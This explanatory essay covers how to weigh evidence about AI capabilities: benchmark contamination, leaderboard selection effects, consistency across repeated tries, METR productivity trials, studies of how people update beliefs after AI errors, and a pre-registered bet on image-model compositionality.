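*Contamination* is the leaking of test questions or answers into training data. It can happen unintentionally, because developers train models on enormous amounts of web text, and people post and discuss benchmark questions on the web. Like a student who saw the exam questions beforehand, a model with a contaminated score may have the ability being tested, but the score is poor evidence of it.

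*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), a study of 20 benchmarks, presents direct evidence of leaked test questions. The study examined *base models*, which have been trained on general text but not yet taught to follow instructions. Some of these models reproduced complete test questions and reference answers that were not in the prompt. When the researchers gave no credit for the leaked questions, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed.

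If a model reproduces a long question word for word, that is strong evidence that it saw the question in training. It doesn't show that the model would otherwise have got the answer wrong. Removing all credit for the questions the researchers caught may therefore lower the score too much, while leaks they missed would still inflate the rest of it.

*Testset slot guessing* can detect contamination even if a model doesn't recite whole questions. The tester hides a part of a question that nobody could work out from the rest, and asks the model to fill it in. For example, a question about the capital of Australia might offer Canberra, Sydney, Perth and a hidden fourth city. Knowing the right answer doesn't help anyone guess whether the fourth option was Melbourne or Hobart. A model that restores hidden options much more often than chance has probably seen the questions.

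*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applied this method to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three models correctly guessed the hidden parts much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. They still guessed some correctly on the new questions, which the researchers attributed to patterns in how the options were written. A correct guess therefore doesn't prove contamination by itself, and testers need new questions for comparison.

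Testing models on new questions is also the simplest way to check a score. Bean and colleagues report that models did significantly worse on a new set of problems similar to those in GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, and consider contamination the likely reason. The comparison is fair only if the new problems are no harder than the old ones, which testers can check by giving both sets to people.

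*Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes that a recent publication date doesn't prove that a test is free of contamination, since new text can repeat old material. A model with web access can also look up the answers during the test, which *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) calls *search-time contamination*.

Keeping questions secret helps with both. Kelly and colleagues kept 432 of the 544 questions in *Humanity's First Exam* private. Unsolved problems offer more protection because there is no answer to leak, although some supposedly open Erdős problems turned out to have solutions in old papers.

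### The best of many versions

A company can also raise a score by testing many versions of a model and publishing the best result. The best-known dispute about this concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operator turns the votes into scores, and the difference between two scores predicts how often one model will beat the other:

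chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400))

A lead of 50 points means that A should win about 57% of the time, and a lead of 100 points about 64%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that in the three months before Meta released Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private versions of its models on the leaderboard and Google tested 10. The companies did not have to publish the scores of versions they chose not to release.

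Publishing only the best score biases the reported result upwards because every score contains some luck. Suppose several versions are equally good, and luck moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of *s* points. On average, the best score will be 0.56 × *s* points above the true level with 2 versions, 1.5 × *s* with 10, and 2.2 × *s* with 50.

Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of a model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

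Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap could easily be due to chance. With errors of that size, the highest score among 27 identical entries would be about 20 points too high on average.

Arena, the operator, replied that the overlapping margins prove its point, because the two copies got the same score within ordinary statistical noise. Both sides are right about this experiment, since the difference was noise and a company can benefit from noise when it chooses which score to publish.

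Singh and colleagues disagree more with Arena about how much testing several versions raises the best score. In their simulation, testing 20 versions raised it by about 50 points. A summary elsewhere in the paper still gives about 100 points for 10 versions, which would require versions that differ more than twice as much as those in the simulation. Arena objected that the simulation's amount of variation was arbitrary. Its own analysis put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in.

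New votes remove the luck only gradually if the operator adds them to the old ones. If a version is selected on 2,000 votes and then collects 2,000 more, about half of the gain from luck remains in the combined score. Arena said that if a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes after release. It also said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and any developer could submit several versions. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since Arena runs the leaderboard and some of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on it.

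Some of the gain from testing many versions is real, because if the versions differ in quality, testing helps a company find the one voters like best. Arena considers this a good thing. But a model can become better at winning votes without becoming better at much else. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on increasing amounts of Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the training had limited benefits on other tasks. Arena pointed out that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result may not hold for human voters.

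### Once or every time

A system that is right 90% of the time will be right five times in a row only about 59% of the time (0.9^5). This assumes that the tries are independent, meaning that a mistake on one try doesn't make a mistake on the next more likely, which is often not true of language models.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% on the strict measure, which requires all 16 runs of a task and its variants to be right. If their mistakes had been independent, that average would have been about 60%.

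The models did better than that because their mistakes clustered on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra improved only from 97.8% to 97.9% when it had four tries instead of one, because it nearly always failed the same few questions. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, four tries raised the figure from 68.7% to 83.6%, because it made many of its mistakes on only some tries. A user can catch these inconsistent mistakes by asking several times and comparing the answers, but catching the repeated ones requires finding out which questions the model gets wrong.

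Asking a different model is a better but imperfect check. Kelly and colleagues found that different models tended to fail the same variant of a task. In one set of four spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same puzzle.

The average also hides large differences between kinds of task. The nine best models met the strict standard on 83% to 97% of the text-only tasks, but on only 64% to 89% of those with images. Visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. In 8% of them, the model gave the answer to a familiar puzzle or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that made the question different. Training on similar questions can therefore lower a score as well as raise it.

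Individual human raters got 90.8% of the original questions right, using only pen and paper or a plain notepad. The selection of questions favoured them, because the researchers dropped any that fewer than three of four raters had solved. The best models still had higher single-try scores, even though the researchers had also selected for questions that models failed. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the models' scores also include the variants.

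Nobody gave the raters all four variants four times each, so the study can't show whether people are more consistent than the models. It does show that a company can't rely on a single-try score of 97% when automating a task that has to work every time.

### From tests to real work

In early 2025, models were scoring well on programming benchmarks, and in experiments with small, artificial tasks, AI had made programmers much faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at METR, the evaluation organisation, that tested whether these results held for ordinary work.

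They recruited 16 experienced developers, who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks that they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs. The researchers then randomly decided, task by task, whether the developer could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers measured the effect as

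change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, so a task that would have taken two hours took about two hours and 23 minutes. The developers had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts 38%.

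The trial is strong evidence that people can misjudge how much AI helps them. It is weaker evidence about how AI affects programming in general, because these developers knew their projects extremely well and the projects had high standards. The researchers warned that AI could still be useful in other settings, and that later models could speed up the same developers.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers, and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported these results the following February, along with the range for the original trial. A negative number means AI saved time.

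| Group | Estimated change in time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero. METR also considers the data unreliable because some developers refused to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

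Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. If the developer leaves those five out of the experiment, it will show no effect, although AI saves a quarter of the total time. METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some people from taking part, and developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to record their time.

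The follow-up means the 19% slowdown is no longer a good guide to how AI affects developers' speed, but it doesn't provide a reliable new estimate. METR believes AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

Because some people refuse to work without AI, METR has since tried giving everyone AI and varying the model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. Those who used Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covers only one task, and it can't show how much either model helps compared with using no AI.

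Other measures of productivity have their own validity problems. Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated from this that AI coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Kwa recognises that eight times the code isn't eight times the research, but the estimate still depends on each line being as useful as before, and others at METR disagree with it.

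Producing more code may also just move the delay to code review. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms, found that AI tools increased coding productivity, but that the gains did not fully carry over to how much software the firms produced. When developers used AI agents, colleagues took longer to review the code and asked for more changes.

High scores don't yet guarantee that a model can do a whole job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's own capabilities index. None met the standard Epoch AI set for an employee. But a model that falls short of this standard can still save an employee a great deal of time.

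### Doubts that a check can settle

One objection to these standards is that they give sceptics an excuse to dismiss any success. If a model scores well, they can blame contamination. If it scores well on new questions, they can call the test too narrow, and if it does well in real work, they can say the company picked its best example.

The remedy is the same as for excuses about failures: each doubt should come with a check that could remove it.

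| Doubt | Check that could remove it |
|---|---|
| The test measures something else | Other tests of the same ability, in different formats |
| The answers were in the training data | New, private questions of equal difficulty |
| The company published the best of many versions | A new test of the released version alone |
| The model was lucky | Repeated tries, with the questions reworded |
| The answer only looks right | A computer-checked proof, or another independent check |
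| The ability won't carry over to work | A randomised trial on the work itself |

Until someone runs the check, the doubt weakens the evidence but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose a model with a certain ability would reach a given score 90% of the time, while a model without it would reach that score only if the answers had leaked. If a reader puts the chance of a leak at 20%, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.2, or 4.5, in favour of the ability. If the model does equally well on new, private questions, and the reader puts the chance that those leaked at 2%, the ratio for the new result is 0.9 ÷ 0.02, or 45.

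How much contamination inflates a score also matters. An increase from 88% to 90% makes little difference to most decisions, and *Uncheatable Eval* points out that inflated scores don't necessarily change which model ranks first.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes the checks that apply to it. Claude could not have copied the proof from its training data, because nobody had proved the hypothesis before. Several programs have confirmed the proof's steps. Someone who still doubts the proof needs to point to a fault in the checking.

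## How people's beliefs respond to AI errors and successes

A reader who knows that a report is accurate still has to decide what it implies about untested tasks. People often make such judgements about each other, inferring that someone who can't add 7 and 5 probably can't do calculus, and that someone who can do calculus can almost certainly add 7 and 5. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) propose that people judge AI in much the same way, which they call *human projection*. If they are right, people will think an AI system is incompetent when it fails an easy task and brilliant when it passes a hard one, even when neither conclusion is justified.

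### Why easy failures and hard successes seem so informative

Human projection combines two assumptions. People assume that whoever attempts a set of tasks has a single level of ability, so that success depends on that ability and on how hard the task is. They also estimate how hard a task is for AI partly from how hard it is for people:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for AI

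The number λ is the degree of projection, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

The first assumption works well for people, and designers of school tests rely on it. Suppose a strong student solves 98% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak student solves 80% and 20%. Suppose also that a strong AI model solves 90% of these problems and a weak model 70%, whether or not people find them easy. The table gives the likelihood ratio for each result in this invented example.

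| Result | If a student did it | If an AI model did it |
|---|---|---|
| Fails an easy problem | 10 to 1 for the weaker student | 3 to 1 for the weaker model |
| Fails a hard problem | 2 to 1 for the weaker student | 3 to 1 for the weaker model |
| Solves an easy problem | 1.2 to 1 for the stronger student | 1.3 to 1 for the stronger model |
| Solves a hard problem | 3 to 1 for the stronger student | 1.3 to 1 for the stronger model |

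Someone who judged the models by the students' ratios would read too much into a failure on an easy problem or a success on a hard one, and too little into a failure on a hard one. But the students' ratios would be about right if the same problems were hard for the models as for people. How badly projection misleads people therefore depends on the model and the tasks.

### The mathematics experiments

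Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each one's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. In August 2023 they gave the same problems to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. It solved 82%, compared with 67% for the average person, and its accuracy varied little with how difficult people found the problem.

They then asked 911 other participants to estimate the chance that ChatGPT had solved particular problems, and asked another 222 the same about a randomly chosen person. The instructions didn't mention difficulty. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, participants' estimates were 6.5 points lower for a person and 3.2 points lower for ChatGPT. Participants gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, overestimating it on easy problems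 and underestimating it on hard ones.

The smaller drop for ChatGPT might mean that people only half project, or that they project fully but think machines are better at mathematics in general. To check, Dreyfuss and Raux looked at the 10% of participants who were most optimistic about other people's mathematics. These participants' estimates for other people fell by 3.5 points for each 10-point rise in difficulty, almost the same as for ChatGPT, which suggests that higher expectations of machines explain at least part of the difference.

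In a second task, participants estimated ChatGPT's chance on one problem, learned how it had done on another, and then revised their estimate. Of those in the main analysis, 386 learned of a success and 425 of a failure. The hard problems were ones that roughly 80% of people fail, and the easy ones were problems that fewer than 10% fail. The slopes that Dreyfuss and Raux report imply that:

- a success on a hard problem raised estimates by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one (95% confidence interval roughly 9 to 18)
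- a failure on an easy problem lowered estimates by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one (roughly 1 to 9).

Both results fit the hypothesis, but the evidence is much stronger for hard successes. People who worry that silly mistakes damage AI's reputation might have expected stronger evidence for failures. Participants who learned of a ChatGPT failure also failed a comprehension check more often, and the researchers replaced those who failed it, so the people who remained in that group may not have been typical.

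Using ChatGPT also made it especially easy to show that projection misleads. When Dreyfuss and Raux gave the problems to Google's Bard, its success rate fell by about 3 points for each 10-point rise in human difficulty. That is close to the drop participants expected of ChatGPT, so if they had been judging Bard, they would have been right about how much worse it did on harder problems.

#### Learning from experience

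To test whether people correct themselves as they see more results, Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 participants make 60 choices between a person and an AI, with feedback after each choice. People succeeded on 78% of the problems with a blue label and 23% of those with a green label, while the AI succeeded on 66% of each. The best policy was to choose the person for blue problems and the AI for green ones.

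In theory, someone who projects completely will never settle on the best policy, which is to use the AI for the hard problems and people for the easy ones. They notice that the AI beats people on the hard problems, conclude that it has more ability, and expect it to win on the easy ones too. Half the participants saw an AI that had a name, typed out its answers and came with descriptions that made it sound like a person. In this group, 34% ended up using the AI for everything and 55% chose the best policy. Among those who saw it presented as a neutral "black box", 15% used it for everything and 73% chose the best policy.

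The human touches made the mistake more common, but even with them, more than half the participants found the best policy. Experience can evidently correct projection.

Never using the AI would have been a worse mistake than using it for everything. On ten problems of each colour, the best policy would give 14.4 correct answers on average, using the AI for everything 13.2, and never using it 10.1. Avoiding AI is also harder to correct, because someone who gives up on it after a bad first impression stops seeing how it performs.

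### A chatbot for parents

Dreyfuss and Raux ran their field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the website ParentData that answers questions about pregnancy and young children. Dewey matches each question to one on a prepared list and displays the prepared answer. Sometimes it picks the wrong match. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, Dewey might explain where in the car to install it, or recommend a brand of baby food. Neither answer helps the parent, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

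The researchers collected five pairs of real conversations like this. In each pair, two parents had asked the same thing in different words, and other parents rated the two answers as equally useless. The answers differed in how likely the raters thought a reasonable person would be to misunderstand the question in the same way.

In the main experiment, 905 people who had or were expecting children each read three useful answers and then two useless ones. For 451 participants, the useless answers were the more reasonable ones from each pair, and for the other 454 they were the less reasonable ones. Participants who saw the less reasonable answers lowered their estimate of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than those who saw the more reasonable ones, and their trust in it fell by 75% more. At the end, everyone could choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles. The chatbot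 was the choice of 49% of those who had seen the more reasonable answers and 39% of those who had seen the less reasonable ones.

Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6) used Dewey. With so few users, the evidence about real use is much weaker than the evidence about beliefs.

This experiment varied how human the mistakes seemed, not how hard the questions were, so it supports a broader version of the hypothesis than the mathematics experiments do. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found a similar tendency when people predicted the choices GPT-4o would make on a person's behalf. Their average predictions were much closer to people's actual choices than to GPT-4o's.

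Whether the parents were wrong to react as they did is less clear. Dewey's answers were mostly very useful, and Dreyfuss and Raux argue that an odd mistake is a weak indicator of its overall quality. But the participants had seen only five conversations, and an answer about baby food is some reason to suspect that a system can't tell what people are asking. The researchers decline to call projection a bias. A user who knows little about how an AI system works may have no better starting point than what a person would do.

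### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied what people infer across many subjects, not only mathematics. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law and chemistry to logic puzzles.

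For most pairs of questions chosen at random, people didn't change their estimate. They saw no connection, for example, between a question about a television comedy and basic arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained a program to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and focused the later stages of the survey on those.

The program predicted that people would change their estimate 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. In one typical case, it predicted that a right answer to a simple question about colours would barely change people's expectations for a difficult chemistry question, while a wrong answer would lower them. This is what projection predicts, although Vafa and colleagues warn that such patterns don't hold everywhere.

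#### When a better model gets worse results

People's inferences about a model matter because they determine which tasks people give it. Vafa and colleagues give an example of two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do advanced calculus but not basic calculus. A user who tries the first model gives it only arithmetic, but a user who tries the second concludes that it can do any mathematics and gives it arithmetic, basic calculus and advanced calculus. With 100 questions of each kind, the first model gets all 100 right and the second gets 200 out of 300. The second model's user therefore sees 100 mistakes and the first model's user sees none, even though the second model is better.

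To test whether something like this happens with real models, the researchers compared people's expectations with the answers of eight models. Their score is higher when people are confident in right answers and doubtful of wrong ones, and wrong answers count for more the surer a user wants to be before relying on the model. The table gives the scores for GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, and Alpaca, a much smaller model.

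| How sure the user wants to be | GPT-4 | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.392 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scores best in the first row and worst in the last. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. This is probably because a better model gets more of the first questions right, which raises people's expectations for the rest, including the questions it will get wrong.

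However, the reversal is small. The score in the last row almost entirely measures how much people doubted the answers that turned out to be wrong. They gave both models a little over a 60% chance of getting those questions right, with a difference of only one or two percentage points. The comparison used 500 pairs of questions, and GPT-4 presumably got fairly few wrong, so a gap of that size may be due to chance. The expectations also came from the program, not from people who had used these models. The data better support the weaker conclusion that people had little idea which questions any of the models would fail. All eight models are now several generations old.

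### An experiment in which easy errors mattered little

If people judge how hard a task is for AI by how hard it is for humans, they should be less willing to use a tool that fails at easy tasks than one that fails equally often at hard tasks. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, a preregistered experiment with 577 adults in the United States.

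Participants first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from a simple chain of three boxes to more complicated ones with forks. The researchers controlled the results so that the tool failed on one, three or five diagrams. Some participants saw it fail on the simplest diagrams, and others saw it fail on the most complex.

Participants then saw new diagrams and bid for the chance to use the tool on each one, which would earn them 50 cents if the tool succeeded. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the drawn price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what they think the attempt is worth. Someone who expects the tool to succeed half the time should bid 25 cents.

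| Failures seen in ten attempts | Value of an attempt at that failure rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

More failures led to lower bids, as the researchers had predicted. But it made little difference whether the failures were on easy or hard tasks. The average bids were 23 cents and 25 cents respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.161).

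That doesn't show that the difference is zero. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect an effect of about 5 cents, and their results are compatible with easy errors lowering bids by 3 or 4 cents, which is at least as much as two additional errors did. Bids also responded weakly to everything, which makes small effects hard to detect. The value of an attempt fell by 20 cents between the top and bottom rows of the table, but bids fell by only 6 cents, perhaps because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and expected to do worse than the demonstration.

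### What could reconcile the results

Beliefs may change without any change in use. After the bidding, Anthis and colleagues repeated some survey questions about AI, such as whether it makes the participant more productive. Expectations of AI had fallen further among people who saw easy errors (p = 0.036), even though their bids were not clearly lower. The parenting experiment similarly found large effects on belief and a smaller, less certain effect on use. However, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) found that people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy were the main influence on whether they relied on it. A large enough change in belief should therefore eventually affect use.

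The kind of error an AI makes may also matter less than whether it made one. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI that looks for people near railway tracks. Ratings fell by about 30 points when the AI missed someone who was barely visible, and by about 12 points more when the person was easy to see. An experiment just sensitive enough to detect the larger effect may miss the smaller one.

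*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with large effects too. Participants made estimates, saw an AI's recommendation and could then revise their answer. After ignoring a recommendation that contradicted something they were almost certain of, participants revised their answer on the next task in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% at other times. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants, rounds and recommendations, the gap shrank to 0.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Most of the original gap probably arose because people who seldom listen to the AI are also the ones who most often dismiss it as obviously wrong, rather than because one obvious mistake halved the AI's influence.

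The type of task could also matter. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people don't mind a tool's odd weaknesses if they can see them. People use calculators, for example, even though calculators can't hold a conversation. Their participants watched ten similar diagrams in rough order of difficulty, so the pattern was easy to spot. Someone who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams could bid less on those and more on complex ones, which would leave the average bid unchanged. A user who sees one absurd answer from a chatbot can't infer a similar pattern from it.

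#### One system or all of them

Laboratory participants usually judge one system doing one job, but someone who reads about AI failures may draw conclusions about other jobs and other systems. Biswas and colleagues studied whether people carry their judgments from one job to another. In their study, 240 people used the same simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures. The AI's accuracy differed between tasks. When a participant's estimate of that accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues think a rational user would form a new estimate for each task, but some carry-over is reasonable if a system that is good at one job tends to be good at others.

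Within each task, people changed their estimates in the right direction but only about half as much as the evidence warranted. If the results justified lowering an estimate from 80% to 60%, a typical participant would have lowered it only to about 70%. This counts against the idea that people always overreact to what AI does.

Biswas and colleagues cite two earlier studies as evidence that people generalise from one system to others. Richardson and colleagues found that people who had used one bad algorithm became less willing to use unrelated ones. Manoli and colleagues found that people who saw one AI behave harmfully became more distrustful of AI systems in general, and that they generalised less when a human behaved harmfully. If that is right, people are more inclined to see all AI systems as alike than to see all humans as alike.

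In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) showed 900 people identical sequences of successes and failures and told them that the source was an AI model, a human forecaster or dice. A better record made people most confident about the next result if they thought the source was human and least confident if they thought it was dice, with AI again in between.

### From experiments to public opinion

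The AI stories people share most are probably successes at hard tasks and failures at easy ones, and projection makes these results the most persuasive. But none of the experiments in this section tested whether viral mistakes and famous proofs have distorted what the public thinks of AI. Participants saw test answers, diagrams, chatbot replies or lists of results, not news stories or screenshots on social media, and researchers measured their beliefs within minutes. On this evidence, the claim that selected errors shape public opinion is an inference from laboratory studies.

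News stories may affect beliefs less than the experiments suggest, because readers forget them or have better evidence from using AI themselves. They may also affect beliefs more, because stories accumulate and readers seldom know how many attempts were made for each one reported.

The wording of stories about AI may also affect what people believe. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) argues that describing AI in human terms misleads the public, journalists and even experts. One example is the headline "Computers are getting better than humans at reading", which reported scores on a benchmark that models could do well on by using statistical shortcuts. The black-box experiment gives this argument some support, since removing the human touches improved people's decisions. But the essay does not measure what readers of such headlines came to believe.

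More direct evidence would require other kinds of study. An analysis of news coverage could count how often stories report AI successes and failures, and how often they mention the number of attempts. This would show what readers see but not how it affects them. To measure the effect, researchers could show randomly chosen readers a story about a success or a failure, then ask them several weeks later what they think AI can do.

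Surveys that compare experts with the public are hard to interpret. A gap between the two groups could arise because experts use better models, know more about the field or have a stake in it, rather than because the public has seen misleading stories. Experts are also not a reliable standard of truth, since those who made predictions for METR's first programming trial got the direction of the effect wrong. A better survey would ask both groups whether a particular model can do a particular task, and researchers would then test the model on that task.

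Anthis and colleagues also asked participants how often they read or watch anything about AI. Among those who answered "rarely" or "never", people who had seen five easy errors bid significantly less than people who had seen five hard ones. Those who followed AI more closely showed no such difference. The researchers had not predicted this result and found it while exploring their data, so it needs a new experiment to confirm it. If it holds up, easy errors have the most influence on people who rarely follow AI, who are also the least likely to see such errors in the news.

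## Setting the criterion before the result

If two people who disagree about AI wait for a result before deciding what it would show, each can usually find a reading that suits them. They can prevent this by writing down in advance what will count as success. This stops an optimist from counting a near miss as a success and a sceptic from deciding after a success that the test was never a good one.

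Suppose an optimist and a sceptic have five plausible, independent tests of some ability. A strong model has an 80% chance of passing each one and a weak model has a 20% chance. If they choose one test beforehand, the strong model is four times as likely to pass it as the weak model. If the optimist chooses after seeing the results, the weak model will have passed at least one test 67% of the time (1 − 0.8^5), and the strong model is only about 1.5 times as likely to have done so. The sceptic gains just as much by waiting, because the strong model will fail at least one test 67% of the time.

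A useful criterion fixes six things:

- the task, including the exact prompts and what counts as a correct result
- the system, including its settings and tools
- the number of tries, and how many of them must succeed
- the judge, who should have no stake in the outcome
- the date
- the larger claim that the result is meant to test.

People often leave out the last of these, and then both sides can accept a result and still disagree about what it means.

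Written forecasts also let people find out which way they tend to be wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts, including his own, against 18 months of progress. Most forecasters expected AI to advance more slowly than it did, while AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

### Scott Alexander's bet on image generation

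In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, used OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 to design stained glass windows. It drew most of the things he asked for but combined them incorrectly. When he asked for a woman with a raven on her shoulder, one result was half woman and half raven. Alexander expected a few months of further research to fix such problems with *compositionality*, the ability to combine parts correctly.

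A reader called Vitor disagreed. He thought the mistakes showed that these systems had no internal model of the world, and that truly solving the problem would be "AI-complete", or as hard as building human-level AI. They agreed to settle it with a $100 bet. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms. On 1 June 2025 they would ask the best image model available for:

1. a stained glass picture of a woman in a library, where the raven on her shoulder has a key in its mouth
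2. an oil painting of a factory, where a man looks at a cat wearing a top hat
3. digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
4. a 3D render of an astronaut in space, who holds a fox wearing lipstick
5. pixel art of a cathedral, where a farmer holds a red basketball.

The model would make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten images was correct in every detail. If he and Vitor disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would decide.

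| Date | Model | Who judged | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| The same images | Imagen | Ten outside raters | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Five outside raters | 2 of 5 |
| Late 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander and Gwern | 5 of 5 |

#### The early claim of victory

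Alexander announced his first win in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google's Imagen would not draw people, so he replaced the people in the prompts with robots. He counted the pictures of the cat, the llama and the basketball as correct. The robot in the basketball picture barely looked like a farmer, but he accepted it because asking for a robot had made the prompt harder.

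Vitor wrote that he disagreed and was not conceding, in a comment on a post by Marcus. Surge AI, which provides human ratings of AI output, then asked ten of its raters to check the images. Only the cat clearly passed. The raters split evenly on whether the llama had a bell on its tail, and none thought the robot looked like a farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim.

The limit on tries also mattered. Another Google model, PARTI, got two prompts right within ten images and a third on the eleventh. Without a limit agreed beforehand, Alexander could have counted the third.

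On the forecasting site Metaculus, *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community estimate of 90% that Alexander would win by the end of 2023, but he did not. Chen (2024), in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, reports that DALL-E 3 got the cat prompt right in nine of ten images and the farmer prompt in two, but failed every time on the other three prompts. Midjourney got none of its 50 images right.

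The verdict could depend on who was judging. In late 2024, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave that model four out of five, while Alexander gave three to a set of Imagen 3 images from about the same time. The final result was clearer, because GPT-4o produced all five scenes on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, although he had to allow for the picture's yellow tint to call the basketball red.

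#### How hard the bet was to win

Three correct images out of 50 could have won the bet if each was for a different prompt. DALL-E 3 made 11 correct images but lost because they covered only two prompts.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of getting any one image right. It then has a 65% chance of producing at least one correct image in ten, and about a 77% chance of doing so for at least three of the five prompts, which is enough to win the bet. With only one image per prompt, its chance of winning would be less than 1%. The bet therefore tested whether a model could produce at least one correct image of each scene, and a quite unreliable model could have passed.

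GPT-4o did better than the terms required. If the five prompts were a random sample of similar prompts, five successes on the first try would be consistent with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 57% to 100%.

#### Vitor's concession and complaints

Vitor conceded. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that he had been slightly too pessimistic about progress and would have won with a two-year time limit. In retrospect, he thought the prompts were a bit too easy.

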